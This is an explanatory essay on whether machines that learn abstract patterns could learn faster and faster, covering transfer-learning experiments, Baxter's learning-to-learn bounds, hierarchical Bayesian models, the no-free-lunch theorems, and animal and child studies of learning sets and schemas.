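# Whether machines that learn abstract patterns could learn faster and faster

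## What is the argument, and what would count as learning faster?

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules written by a person. Such programs have usually needed a great deal of data. According to an old argument in AI forecasting, that need will keep shrinking, because some patterns hold across many situations that differ in their details. Epidemics, rumours and chain letters all spread by contact, fast at first and then more slowly as they run out of new people to reach, so someone who understands one of them can learn about the others more quickly. A machine that could pick up such abstract patterns would need less experience for each new problem. It could use the experience it saved to find more patterns, which might help it learn even faster.

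Discussions of this idea tend to confuse three claims: that a system is skilled, that it learns new things quickly, and that its learning keeps speeding up. A machine may be highly skilled but slow to learn, or it may learn quickly without its learning ever speeding up.

### How the machines in question learn

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

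A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how developers now build one. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a vast body of human-made material. They then train it further on curated data and on artificial tasks that reward success. Over the past year, these later rounds have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Developers then freeze the weights, and people use the model in that fixed state.

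A frozen model can still adapt through in-context learning. If a user's input includes a few worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle, the model will often apply the pattern correctly to a new case. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, also uses the term for the ability to generalise rules that were absent from training and appear only in the current input. An agent is a model that can act, for example by running a program or moving a robot arm, and then use the result to choose its next step.

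### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines can learn abstract patterns, and not only the particular cases in their data.
2. A learner that has such patterns learns a new task more quickly when the task contains them.
3. The benefit reaches unfamiliar tasks as well as close relatives of old ones.
4. Quicker learning gives the learner more patterns, or better ones.

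Therefore the larger stock of patterns speeds up the next round of learning, which enlarges the stock again, and capability compounds.

None of these steps guarantees the next. A learner can have access to a general pattern and get little use out of it. Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a classic experiment on this in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995). His programs had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in photographs, with a single picture of each to learn from. Programs that started from nothing classified about 60 per cent of new pictures correctly, where guessing would give 50. Programs that also had a hundred pictures each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book reached about 75 per cent. Those pictures held no information about shoes, but they showed an abstract pattern: how any object's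 image changes as the object turns, moves or catches a different light. Yet one method that had the same extra pictures got only 62 per cent. It trained one network on all the objects at once so that a useful shared representation might form inside it, but with so little data on the new task, this barely helped.

A learner may also speed up only on tasks related to its old ones. Thrun stated that the tasks must be "appropriately related". *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) describes networks that learned pairs of tasks in succession. They learned nearly every task faster after another task than from scratch, but certain memory tasks gained reliably only when the earlier task was also a memory task. *SPIRE* (2026) describes a system that acquires motor skills one after another, in which earlier learning sped up a new skill. To check where the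 benefit came from, the experimenters undid what the system had learned from two compatible earlier skills, and its early performance on the new one dropped in every run. An incompatible skill had contributed nothing. Both studies are good evidence that reuse is real, but their tasks share parts by design, so they do little to support or weaken the claim about unfamiliar tasks.

Even if the benefit carries over to new tasks, quicker learning might not produce a growing supply of patterns. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from rewards and move from one family of tasks to another. Training on a more varied family helped the agents apply what they had learned to new tasks, which supports one step of the argument. But it also inhibited continual learning, in which an agent has to keep learning new material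 as the families change, and this weakens a later step.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more philosophical doubt about the supply, raised by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from things people have written, so they inherit human concepts. Perhaps they can recombine those concepts very quickly but cannot form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, all of it from before Newton, and judge it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. This judgement is an intuition, and nobody can run the test as described because that much pre-Newtonian text does not exist. The group leaves open whether the barrier exists, and suggests that more learning through interaction with the world might remove it if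 it does.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires each new pattern to save enough effort to offset the effort of finding the next. Returns may diminish instead. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, makes this point against I. J. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion", with an example in which a self-improving machine's progress is barely faster than linear.

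### Ngo's version and Chollet's

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave one of the clearest modern statements of the first three premises in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He contrasted two ways to make a capable machine. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each job, much as engineers had to design a specific device for every use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. For example, the language model GPT-2 learned to predict text and then did well on other language tasks without training on them. Ngo's main example was humans, who can work as engineers or lawyers even though evolution and childhood prepared them for a very different life. He attributed much of this ability to abstraction, which lets people "extract common structure from different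 situations" instead of learning about each one separately.

Ngo thought the difference would matter most where data are scarce. For example, there have been too few chief executives to train a machine on their careers, and simulating everything a chief executive has to weigh is not feasible. A machine would first have to develop planning and quick learning on tasks with plentiful data, perhaps by following instructions in a simulated world, and then adapt those skills to the executive's job. Ngo considered it very likely that such machines would eventually reach human level on a wide range of tasks, but he did not say when. He also did not argue that one machine's store of abstractions would make that same machine learn faster and faster. He gave other reasons for growth beyond human level: people can copy a machine cheaply, machines can learn from one another, and machines can do AI research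 that improves the training of their successors. He added that a shortage of computing power might delay the retraining even if the research produced ideas quickly.

Ngo later discussed how a machine might come to have abstractions. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, he placed memorisation and general intelligence on a continuous spectrum. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a high level of abstraction. He conceded that he formed this view after seeing the success of the GPT models, which weakens it as a prediction. Yudkowsky replied that one could accept the spectrum and still doubt that GPT-like designs could get all the way to general intelligence. They disagreed about how far the first premise extends, which is largely an empirical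 question.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, starts with a claim about the world rather than the learner, which he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Just as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads, he suggests, experience seems endlessly new but consists of recombinations of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning". On this view, an intelligent system must extract these reusable pieces from limited experience and recombine them on the spot to fit a situation it has never met. In his judgement, classic deep learning did the extraction decently but inefficiently, and could not do the recombination at all. Chollet dates a change to 2024, when systems that search or train while working on a problem began to succeed on his own test of abstract reasoning.

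Chollet's long-term vision comes close to the full argument. He imagines AI systems that share a global library of program parts. Whenever a system detects that it has written similar routines for several tasks, it writes one general version and adds it to the library for the others to use. Each problem would need to be solved only once, which would make the systems "constantly self-improving". But a library that gains a hundred useful entries every year improves constantly without speeding up. Chollet also rejects outright the conclusion that improvement would become explosive, and in the chapter he dismisses any "singularitarian robot apocalypse" as fantasy. In an interview published as *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he grants that recursive self-improvement is real but says that it typically produces no explosion, because a gain in one part of a system makes another part the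 bottleneck.

An earlier essay by Chollet similarly argued that self-improving systems tend in practice towards linear progress or an S-shaped curve. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Florent Crivello quotes the essay's conclusions and counters that civilisation's progress has already become exponential. Yudkowsky also replied, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but he addressed only whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not try to make the whole case for an explosion.

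Ngo and Chollet both think that a mind copes with novelty by reusing abstractions, but neither infers from this that learning must keep accelerating.

### Skill, learning speed, acceleration and compounding

Suppose a program learns to name species from photographs, starting with trees, then birds, mushrooms, fish and so on, all about equally hard. For each task, we count the labelled photographs it needs before it names nine in ten new pictures correctly. Here are three ways the count could change over six tasks.

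| Photographs needed, tasks 1 to 6 | Learning speed |
|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | Constant |
| 1,000, 400, 200, 150, 150, 150 | Rises, then levels off |
| 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 63, 31 | Keeps rising |

The program with the constant count gains a skill with every task. After fifty tasks it would know thousands of species and do very well on a natural history test, but it would still need a thousand photographs for the fifty-first. Skill is what a system can do now, while learning speed is how little it needs in order to do something new. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compare skill to a road network, which serves the places it already joins, and learning speed to a road-building company, which can connect new ones. The two don't always go together in real models either. *EvaLearn* (2025) tested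 language models on sequences of problems of the same kind, so that they could learn from the earlier ones. Five models benefited and four got slightly worse. On some tasks, a long run of correct answers seemed to reflect what a model already knew more than what it had learned during the sequence.

The program whose count falls to 150 and stays there has become a better learner, but it has stopped improving. Someone who saw only its first three counts, 1,000, 400 and 200, might have forecast 100 and then 50. Many experiments on transfer, the effect of earlier learning on a later task, provide even less evidence of a trend, because they compare a learner that has earlier experience with one that has none. Thrun's study has this form. Such a comparison can show that experience raised learning speed, but showing acceleration, meaning a speed that keeps rising from task to task, requires a longer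 series.

Halving the count every time is acceleration, but it can't continue for long, since ten halvings bring 1,000 photographs below one. On tasks of fixed difficulty, the count eventually reaches a floor however good the learner becomes, so a flat stretch near the floor is little evidence that the learner has stopped improving. To measure further improvement, an experimenter would have to set harder tasks or count something else, such as computation.

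Compounding is a claim about causes, so a series of numbers alone cannot establish it. Suppose the count halves because a curator picks better photographs for every new task. The program accelerates, but its earlier gains don't help produce the later ones. In a compounding learner, whatever made birds quicker to learn than trees also helps the program find what will make mushrooms quicker to learn than birds. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can remove the speed-up the program gained on birds, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the later improvements shrink. The rewinding in *SPIRE* was an intervention of this general kind, but it tested only whether old skills had helped with a new skill, not whether faster learning had led to still faster learning.

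Whether a machine counts as learning faster can depend on how many training examples it has had when it is tested, and on whether its earlier experience is counted. With one picture of each object, Thrun's best neural-network method for reusing earlier tasks led ordinary training by 15 percentage points. With twenty training examples, the lead fell to 2.4 points, at 90.8 per cent against 88.4. Thrun's quick learners had also learned from 500 extra pictures, which a count of pictures for the shoe task alone leaves out. This extra training would make little sense for a learner that only ever had to recognise a shoe, but Thrun argued that it is worthwhile when a learner can use it for many later tasks.

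### Three time scales

Learning could speed up within a single session, across a series of tasks that one system works through, or from one generation of models to the next.

Within a session, a model's weights stay fixed and it learns in context. It might need eight examples to solve the first puzzle and three to solve the tenth. This gain disappears when the session ends unless it is saved.

Across a series of tasks, the system has to keep what it gains. It can do this through further training, which changes its weights, or with software that stores notes for an agent to read when the next task begins. The species-naming program is an example of learning across tasks, and so is an employee who is better at picking up new duties in the fifth year than in the first.

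The learner itself changes across generations, as people replace one model with another that learns more from the same data. The process is recursive to the extent that the old model helps make the new one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" whether people still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, and whether growth is explosive or the gains soon stop. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can level off, as the species-naming program did at 150 photographs.

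Speed gained on one scale need not appear on another. Suppose a company releases a model every year, and each release needs fewer examples than the last to grasp a new task in context. To a customer who always uses the newest version, it will seem that a single product is learning faster and faster. Yet each version's weights are frozen, so it may learn just as quickly when it is retired as when it was released. A model's output can also carry over from one scale to another. Genewein and colleagues point out that the tools, proofs and notes a model produces in use can save other models effort straight away, and can later become training data for the next generation.

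The scale of generations is the one with a long series of measurements. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three every year since. This is a sustained rise in learning speed, measured in computation, and it came mostly from many small improvements. They also describe the automation of AI research as having only just begun, so human researchers made the improvements for most of those years. The series is therefore much better evidence of acceleration than of compounding.

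## Why would knowing a general pattern speed up learning?

Learning from examples means choosing among hypotheses, and knowing a general pattern speeds this up by ruling out most of them in advance. If a bag holds ten marbles, each black or white, there are 1,024 possible combinations of colours. Each marble drawn rules out half of the combinations that remain, so someone with no other knowledge has to draw all ten to know every colour. But someone who knows that the marbles in a bag always share a colour can rule out 1,022 combinations before drawing any, and then needs only one marble to decide between the remaining two.

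A learner's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses it will consider. An inductive bias is anything that narrows this space or makes the learner prefer some hypotheses in it to others. Every learner needs some bias, because without any it would have no grounds for predictions about cases it had not seen. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Jonathan Baxter explains that the space has to be large enough to contain a solution but small enough for a reasonable number of examples to single out a good one.

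A standard measure of the size of a hypothesis space is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For the ten marbles, it is ten if any colouring is possible and one if they must all match. If the space contains a perfect hypothesis and the learner always picks one that fits its examples, the upper limit on the learner's error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. So if knowing a pattern cuts the dimension to a tenth, the learner needs about a tenth as many examples for the same limit on error.

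### Learning the pattern from other bags

The learner still has to get the pattern from somewhere. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined someone emptying several bags of marbles and finding that some hold only black marbles and others only white. After drawing one black marble from a new bag, this person can reasonably conclude that the rest of that bag is black too. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) turned this example into a probability model in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, and a simplified version of their model is easy to work through by hand.

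The learner starts with two rival hypotheses about the stack and considers them equally likely. Under the one-colour rule, each bag holds marbles of a single colour, and black bags are as common as white ones. Under the coin-toss hypothesis, an independent coin toss decides each marble's colour.

Three marbles come out of the first bag, all black. The probability of this was 1/2 under the one-colour rule, the chance that the bag was a black one, and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, under the coin-toss hypothesis. Since 1/2 is four times 1/8, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of the rule. Two more bags each yield three marbles of one colour. Each bag multiplies the odds by four, which brings them to 64 to 1.

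Now the learner draws one black marble from a fourth bag. This had a probability of 1/2 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 64 to 1. The probability that the next marble is black is (64/65 × 1) + (1/65 × 1/2), or about 0.99. The same probability for a newcomer, who has seen no earlier bags and still has even odds, is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2), or 0.75. The newcomer would need to draw seven black marbles in a row from the fourth bag to become as confident as the experienced learner.

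An experienced learner therefore needs only one marble from a new bag, instead of seven. Gaining that experience took nine marbles, so the learner uses more marbles in total if there is only one new bag to learn about (ten, against seven without the experience), but fewer if there are two (eleven against fourteen). Thrun justified the extra pictures in his experiment in the same way.

Nelson Goodman called a general rule of this kind an overhypothesis. Kemp and colleagues use the word for any abstract knowledge that determines which hypotheses a learner considers at a more concrete level. The more abstract an overhypothesis is, the more situations it applies to. Suppose a green marble comes out of the fourth bag. A learner who has concluded that each bag has one colour will expect more green ones. A learner who has concluded that each bag is either all black or all white won't know what to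 expect, although both conclusions fitted the earlier bags perfectly. So we can't tell from success on familiar tasks which conclusion a learner has reached, and only the more abstract one helps with something new.

The full model also allows bags with any mixture of colours, so it can learn that a pattern is absent. Kemp and colleagues gave it invented data on twenty members of each of twenty peoples. Skin colour was uniform within each people, but obesity varied. They then gave the model data on one brown-skinned, obese member of a new people. It estimated that about 99 per cent of that people had brown skin, while a version that could not learn general patterns estimated 75 per cent. The full model needed many more observations to conclude that most of them were obese. Adults in an earlier psychological study had drawn the same distinction. The researchers also used the model to explain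 how toddlers might learn that objects with the same name tend to share a shape.

### Why the general rule can come before the particulars

A learner can acquire abstract knowledge before mastering many particular cases, as the marble example shows. Suppose a learner takes two marbles from each of ten new bags, and every pair matches. A single pair favours the one-colour rule by only 2 to 1, but ten pairs favour it by 1,024 to 1, because every bag is evidence about the rule. The only direct evidence about a particular bag's contents is the two marbles taken from it.

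The cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, with Ullman and Tenenbaum, named this effect the "blessing of abstraction" in *Learning a Theory of Causality* (2010). They simulated an ideal learner that had to work out which variables influenced which in fifty separate systems of four variables each. At the same time, it had to discover general laws of causation, such as the law that an outside intervention has no causes within the system. It chose among 691 candidate theories, each combining up to five laws, and among 543 possible structures for each system.

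In most runs the learner found the correct theory with fewer than thirty observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about sixty, it did as well on them as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. It found the theory quickly because its evidence came from many systems. With the same total number of observations, learning was very slow from only five systems but quick from 500, even with a few observations of each. The number of candidates can't explain the speed, since there were more theories than structures and the learner began with no preference among the theories.

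Kemp and colleagues found a similar advantage in spreading examples across more cases, as long as the learner sees more than one example of each. They gave their model 64 marbles, divided evenly among different numbers of one-colour bags. The model's confidence that bags in general are uniform was highest when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it could infer a lot about those bags but little about others. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity, because a single marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match.

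These results support the idea that abstract patterns can be learned quickly, and they suggest that a machine with very broad experience is well placed to learn them. But the results come from idealised learners. Goodman and colleagues had their program check every candidate theory and structure, which would be impossible in a problem of realistic size, and the candidates always included the true theory. The learner also had signals that marked some variables as interventions. Partial signals were enough, but learning was extremely slow without any.

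### How much can shared experience save?

Baxter worked out how much a learner can save when it learns many related tasks together. He first stated the result in *Learning Internal Representations* (1995): with n tasks, the number of examples needed for each task is on the order of

a + b/n

Here b measures the work of learning what the tasks have in common, which is divided among them, and a measures the work of learning what is specific to each one. In a neural network, the shared part might be a set of layers that turn a raw image into a few useful features, such as the presence of a curved stroke. Each task then needs only a small output layer that combines those features. In that case, a grows with the number of features, and b grows with the number of weights in the shared layers.

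The formula leaves out constant factors, so it gives the shape of the saving and not an exact count. With a = 10 and b = 990, it looks like this:

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 109 | 1,090 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 1,990 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 10,990 |

A hundred tasks together need only about twice as many examples as one task alone. New tasks can benefit too. Once the learner has found good features from enough tasks, another task of the same kind needs on the order of a examples instead of a + b, which here means 10 instead of 1,000.

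The result assumes that tasks are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, which Baxter calls an environment. In face recognition, for example, each task could be to recognise a different person. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces, at least one of which must contain good solutions to most tasks in the environment. Baxter sets aside how much computation it takes to find that space. The guarantee for new tasks also covers only the average error. If the average error that the learned features allow is 1 per cent, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 10 per cent or more.

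Within those limits the evidence is strong. The formula is an upper bound, so the number of examples actually needed could be much lower. But for one class of networks with yes-or-no outputs, Baxter proved a nearly matching lower bound. With appreciably fewer examples, any learning method would fail on some set of tasks. The theory does seem to overestimate how many tasks a learner must see before its features work on new ones. The proof requires a number on the order of b. Yet Baxter reports an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, although the network that computed them had several hundred thousand weights.

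So a learner that meets more related tasks needs fewer examples for each one, but the improvement gets smaller. Going from one task to ten saves 891 examples per task, going from ten to a hundred saves 89.1, and going from a hundred to a thousand saves 8.91. The number of examples needed per task keeps falling but can't go below a. The marble example has a minimum too, because however many bags the learner has seen, it must draw one marble from a new bag to find out whether that bag is black or white.

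Baxter found the same kind of decline when he measured information instead of examples. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview he posted online in 2020, reports that as a learner sees more tasks, the information it needs for each one falls to the minimum possible for the environment.

### What would lower the floor?

The floor is what the learner still has to find out about a task once it knows everything it has found the tasks to share. It would fall if some of what remains turned out to follow a pattern too. For example, if the bags in the stack alternate between black and white, a learner that notices this can predict the colour of the next bag without drawing a marble. It no longer has to find out each bag's colour separately, because the colour depends partly on a pattern across the whole stack.

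The same could happen in Baxter's formula. Suppose that eight of the ten examples in *a* go towards learning something that is identical across a large family of tasks, such as all tasks that involve handwriting. After learning it once, the learner would need only two examples for each further task in the family. Going below two would require another pattern, so learning could keep speeding up only as long as there were more such patterns and the learner kept finding them.

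Baxter's learner could not do this by itself, because its designer fixed the family of hypothesis spaces in advance. Baxter calls that choice the hyper-bias, and he left open how far a machine could learn it too. Kemp and colleagues see no reason in principle to stop at any particular number of levels, but their model had three, and they set the top one by hand. More levels could lower the floor several times. For the gains to compound, the speed gained at one level would also have to make the next level easier to find, and neither model has a mechanism for that.

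Making each example more informative can also reduce the minimum number of examples needed. The lower bound applies to yes-or-no tasks, in which a label carries at most one bit. Baxter chose such tasks partly because a single real number can, in theory, convey unlimited information. A note on the new bag that reads "all white, except for one green marble" would give the learner more information than many draws. As with the curator who picks better photographs, the learner could then need fewer examples without having improved.

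If the tasks share nothing that the learner could pick up, b is zero, and learning a thousand tasks takes as much training per task as learning one. If they share everything, a is zero and the training needed per task falls towards zero as tasks are added, but only because a new task contains nothing new to learn.

### The "no free lunch" objection

Everything so far assumes that the tasks have something in common. The no-free-lunch theorems show why this assumption matters. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well, on average, on cases outside their training data. An algorithm that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others, by the same amount in total.

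Treating every possible sequence of black and white marbles as equally likely amounts to being certain that each marble's color was decided by a fair coin toss. A learner with that certainty could draw a thousand black marbles in a row and still give a probability of 1/2 that the next one is black. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter make the general point that under this assumption, the training data provide no evidence about unseen cases.

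This objection to faster learning doesn't hold in the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. Lattimore and Hutter propose that a learner should expect simple explanations to be more likely than complex ones. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

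Wolpert accepts that some problems may be more likely than others, but argues that this alone doesn't show whether a given algorithm suits the world. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all possible problems, of each problem's probability multiplied by how well the algorithm does on it. Performance therefore depends on how well a particular algorithm matches a particular world. In his view, a preference for short programs is another assumption about the world, and it is consistent with the theorems.

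He applies the same reasoning to track records. If Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far, we still need an assumption about the world to conclude that Smith's will win on the next one. The same is true of a machine that has learned each task faster than the last. Baxter admits that learning to learn doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to guess the learner's hyper-bias. But he argues that the guess can be much weaker, since it is far easier to assume that some small set of useful features exists than to say what the features are.

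The theorems rule out a machine that gets faster at learning every conceivable task, but the argument doesn't require one. Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis, for example, explicitly claims that this world is built from reusable parts, and scientists assume something similar whenever they trust a theory because it predicted new data. The theorems are a more serious problem for the premise that the benefit extends to unfamiliar tasks. That premise holds only if the new tasks contain the particular patterns the learner has acquired, and only evidence about those tasks can show whether they do.

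### When the pattern does not hold

Earlier learning can make a learner worse when a new task doesn't follow the old pattern, which researchers call negative transfer. Suppose the fourth bag comes from a different stack, in which each marble has a 0.5 chance of being black, regardless of the others. After seeing one black marble, the newcomer estimates a 0.75 probability that the next is black, and the experienced learner estimates 0.99. Both estimates are too high, but the experienced learner's is much further off.

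How long the damage lasts depends on whether the learner still considers hypotheses that don't fit the pattern. If it has discarded every hypothesis except "all black" and "all white", it will never describe a mixed bag correctly, even after it has seen all ten marbles. A learner with no pattern would describe the bag correctly after the tenth marble. Baxter states the general principle that no amount of data will help when the hypothesis space contains no good solution.

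A learner that doesn't rule out the alternatives can recover, but the more evidence it has for the old pattern, the longer recovery takes. Suppose the strict rule is replaced with a looser one, in which each marble matches the first from its bag 99 times in 100. The three uniform bags then favour the looser rule by about 60 to 1, and a single mismatch brings the odds back almost to even. After fifteen uniform bags, the odds are about 800 million to 1. If the learner then moves to the coin-toss stack without knowing it, it will typically need another thirteen or so informative marbles to return to even odds, and its predictions will be overconfident for most of that time. It would recover sooner if it allowed for the possibility that the stack had changed, but it would then be less confident while the pattern held.

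Baxter notes that learning several tasks at once can also do harm if too many are treated as related, and cites supporting experiments by Rich Caruana. This is consistent with Baxter's theorem, in which extra tasks never raise the bound on examples per task. The bound concerns how many examples the learner needs before its error on the training data is a reliable guide to its error on new data. It does not guarantee that the error is low. If faces, voices and share prices have to pass through one small set of features, the learner may need few examples per task to estimate its error reliably, but that error may be high because no such set serves all three well.

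A learner could avoid much of this harm if it knew which tasks belong together. The grouping is usually obvious in face recognition, but in medicine it may not be clear whether two diagnostic problems share enough to be worth learning jointly. Baxter's theory assumes the grouping is already known, and he listed finding it automatically as an open problem.

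## Do people and animals learn faster as they learn more?

In theory, a learner that has learned many related tasks should need fewer examples for the next one. Psychologists saw this in monkeys in the 1940s, and later researchers found similar effects in rats and toddlers. But since 1901, other psychologists have trained people on one task, tested them on another, and found that very little carries over.

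### Harlow's monkeys

Harry Harlow, of the University of Wisconsin, gave rhesus monkeys a long series of simple puzzles. In each one, a monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, and could push one aside to look for food underneath. The food was always under the same object, although the objects often swapped sides. After several tries, Harlow brought out a new pair. The monkey's first choice with each pair could only be a guess, but it showed the monkey which object had the food. A monkey that chose the same object again after finding food, and switched after finding none, would always be right on the second try.

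*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews a monkey experiment that Harlow published in 1949. On the first eight of 344 puzzles, the monkeys got 52 per cent of second tries right, barely better than guessing. On the last 112, they got more than 90 per cent right. They could not have memorised the answers, because every puzzle used a new pair of objects. Harlow called what they had acquired a "learning set".

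The improvement levelled off, as it almost had to, because second-try success had risen by about 40 percentage points and was less than ten short of 100%. A monkey can't solve a puzzle before it has looked under one of the objects, so the number of tries it needs has a floor, as in Baxter's bound. Harlow's results are good evidence that learning speed rose a great deal, but they don't show whether it would have kept rising, because a two-object puzzle is too easy to reveal any further gain.

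Thomas (2019) points out in *Learning to Learn* that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had drawn very similar curves in 1942 without any data. Bateson used "proto-learning" for progress on a single task and "deutero-learning" for the rise in the rate of that progress from one task to the next. He later proposed a higher order of learning but doubted that anyone could study it by experiment. Compounding would probably belong to this higher order, because it requires a learner to get better at speeding up its own learning.

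### What had the monkeys learned?

The monkeys do not seem to have fully learned the obvious rule, which is to stay with an object that yields food and switch when it doesn't. That rule should also have made them very good at reversal puzzles, in which the food moves to the other object partway through. Practice on ordinary puzzles did help with reversals, but the transfer was far from complete. Chimpanzees did better on a similar test. After repeated reversals with a single pair of objects, they handled new pairs efficiently straight away.

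Medin proposed that monkeys don't need the rule. In his computer simulation, an animal can respond to either object or to the left or right side, and it picks whichever it most expects to bring food. Rewards from earlier puzzles raise its expectations for objects in general, including new ones. It therefore stops being distracted by the objects' positions, and one result is then enough to decide which object it picks. The simulation produced the usual learning curves and a pattern of mistakes much like that of real monkeys. Medin concluded that the monkeys may have learned "what to expect" more than how to learn.

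An expectation that applies to objects the animal has never seen is still a fairly general inductive bias. But Medin's simulation is a reason to interpret learning curves cautiously, because a learner can speed up dramatically without grasping the most abstract pattern in its tasks.

Some rats have learned faster as they learned more. Rats do poorly on visual puzzles. After 1,800 problems, one rat that Thomas cites got only 60 per cent of second tries right, while a rhesus monkey got 85 per cent after 400. Rats do much better with smells. In an experiment Thomas ran with a colleague, three rats chose among three scented balls, and the correct one was always the ball whose scent differed from the other two. On problems 16 to 30, the rats got 87 per cent of second tries right. But they did no better than chance on first tries, which a rat that understood the oddity rule would also have got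 right. The rats also didn't keep getting faster. They averaged 81 per cent on problems 16 to 60, which implies about 78 per cent on problems 31 to 60.

Variety seems to matter more than the amount of practice. Medin describes monkeys that had 2,000 trials on just six puzzles and then learned new ones no better than untrained monkeys. Another group practised on every combination of only four objects, so the right answer kept changing, and these monkeys did very well on new puzzles immediately. This fits Kemp and colleagues' finding that a learner should spread its examples across many cases. The wrong experience can also slow later learning. Squirrel monkeys that were first given food at random on half of 3,000 trials took longer to form a learning set afterwards.

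Learning also depends on age. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow et al., 1960) tested monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. None of the age groups formed learning sets as well as adults, and the youngest barely formed them at all. So when a child learns faster at six than at two, some of the difference may come from a more mature brain rather than from experience.

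### Rats that knew their way around

Knowing a set of connected facts can also speed up learning. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained 18 rats in a square arena with six wells of sand. A rat tasted a flavoured food, such as banana or bacon, in a box at the side, then had to find the well where more of that food was buried. Each flavour was always in the same well. The rats had one trial per flavour every other day and took about ten sessions to beat chance consistently.

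After about a month, the experimenters replaced two of the flavours with new ones in nearby wells and gave each rat a single trial with each. A day later, the rats dug mainly in the correct new well. They had also stored the new knowledge unusually quickly. Rats need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to learn such pairs. Yet when the experimenters destroyed it two days after the single trial, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Other rats, which lost it three hours after the trial, did not remember them.

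Tse and colleagues attribute the speed to a schema, an organised framework of knowledge that new facts can fit into. To test the simpler explanation that the rats had just got used to the procedure, the researchers trained nine more rats in two rooms. Each flavour kept its place in one room, while the places changed every two sessions in the other. The rats then had one trial with each of two new flavours in each room. They remembered where the new flavours were only in the room where the old ones had stayed fixed.

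After a month learning one map, the rats could add to it quickly, but their schema did not noticeably help them learn another map. When the experimenters moved rats from the earlier group to a different room, with new flavours and a new layout, the rats learned about as slowly as they had the first time. This comparison included only eight healthy rats, though, so the experimenters could have missed a modest benefit.

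### Toddlers who learned to look at shape

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, taught young children a general pattern and tracked their vocabulary. The pattern is that most of the first nouns children learn refer to things that share a shape. Cups, for example, come in many colours and materials but are all cup-shaped. Children of 17 months don't yet use this pattern reliably.

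Eight children of that age came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks. They played with four pairs of strange objects that had invented names, such as "zup" and "dax". The two zups had the same shape but differed in colour, size and texture. Eight other children only took the tests. In the last test, an experimenter gave a new name to a new object and asked the child for another one. The trained children picked the object of the same shape 70 per cent of the time. The untrained children picked it 34 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

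The trained children also learned more names at home. Over eight weeks they gained 41.4 object names on average, compared with 13.8 for the others. Both groups had started with fewer than twenty. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned, so the training had not made the children better at learning words in general.

The word counts came from parents, and taking part may have led them to teach their children more at home. A second experiment with 24 toddlers makes this less likely. Some learned names for objects grouped by shape, some learned names for objects grouped by colour or texture, and some played with the same-shaped objects without hearing names. All the parents came in every week, but only the children who heard names for same-shaped objects learned the general rule and sped up. Each group had only eight children, though, and the invented categories followed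 shape more neatly than real ones do.

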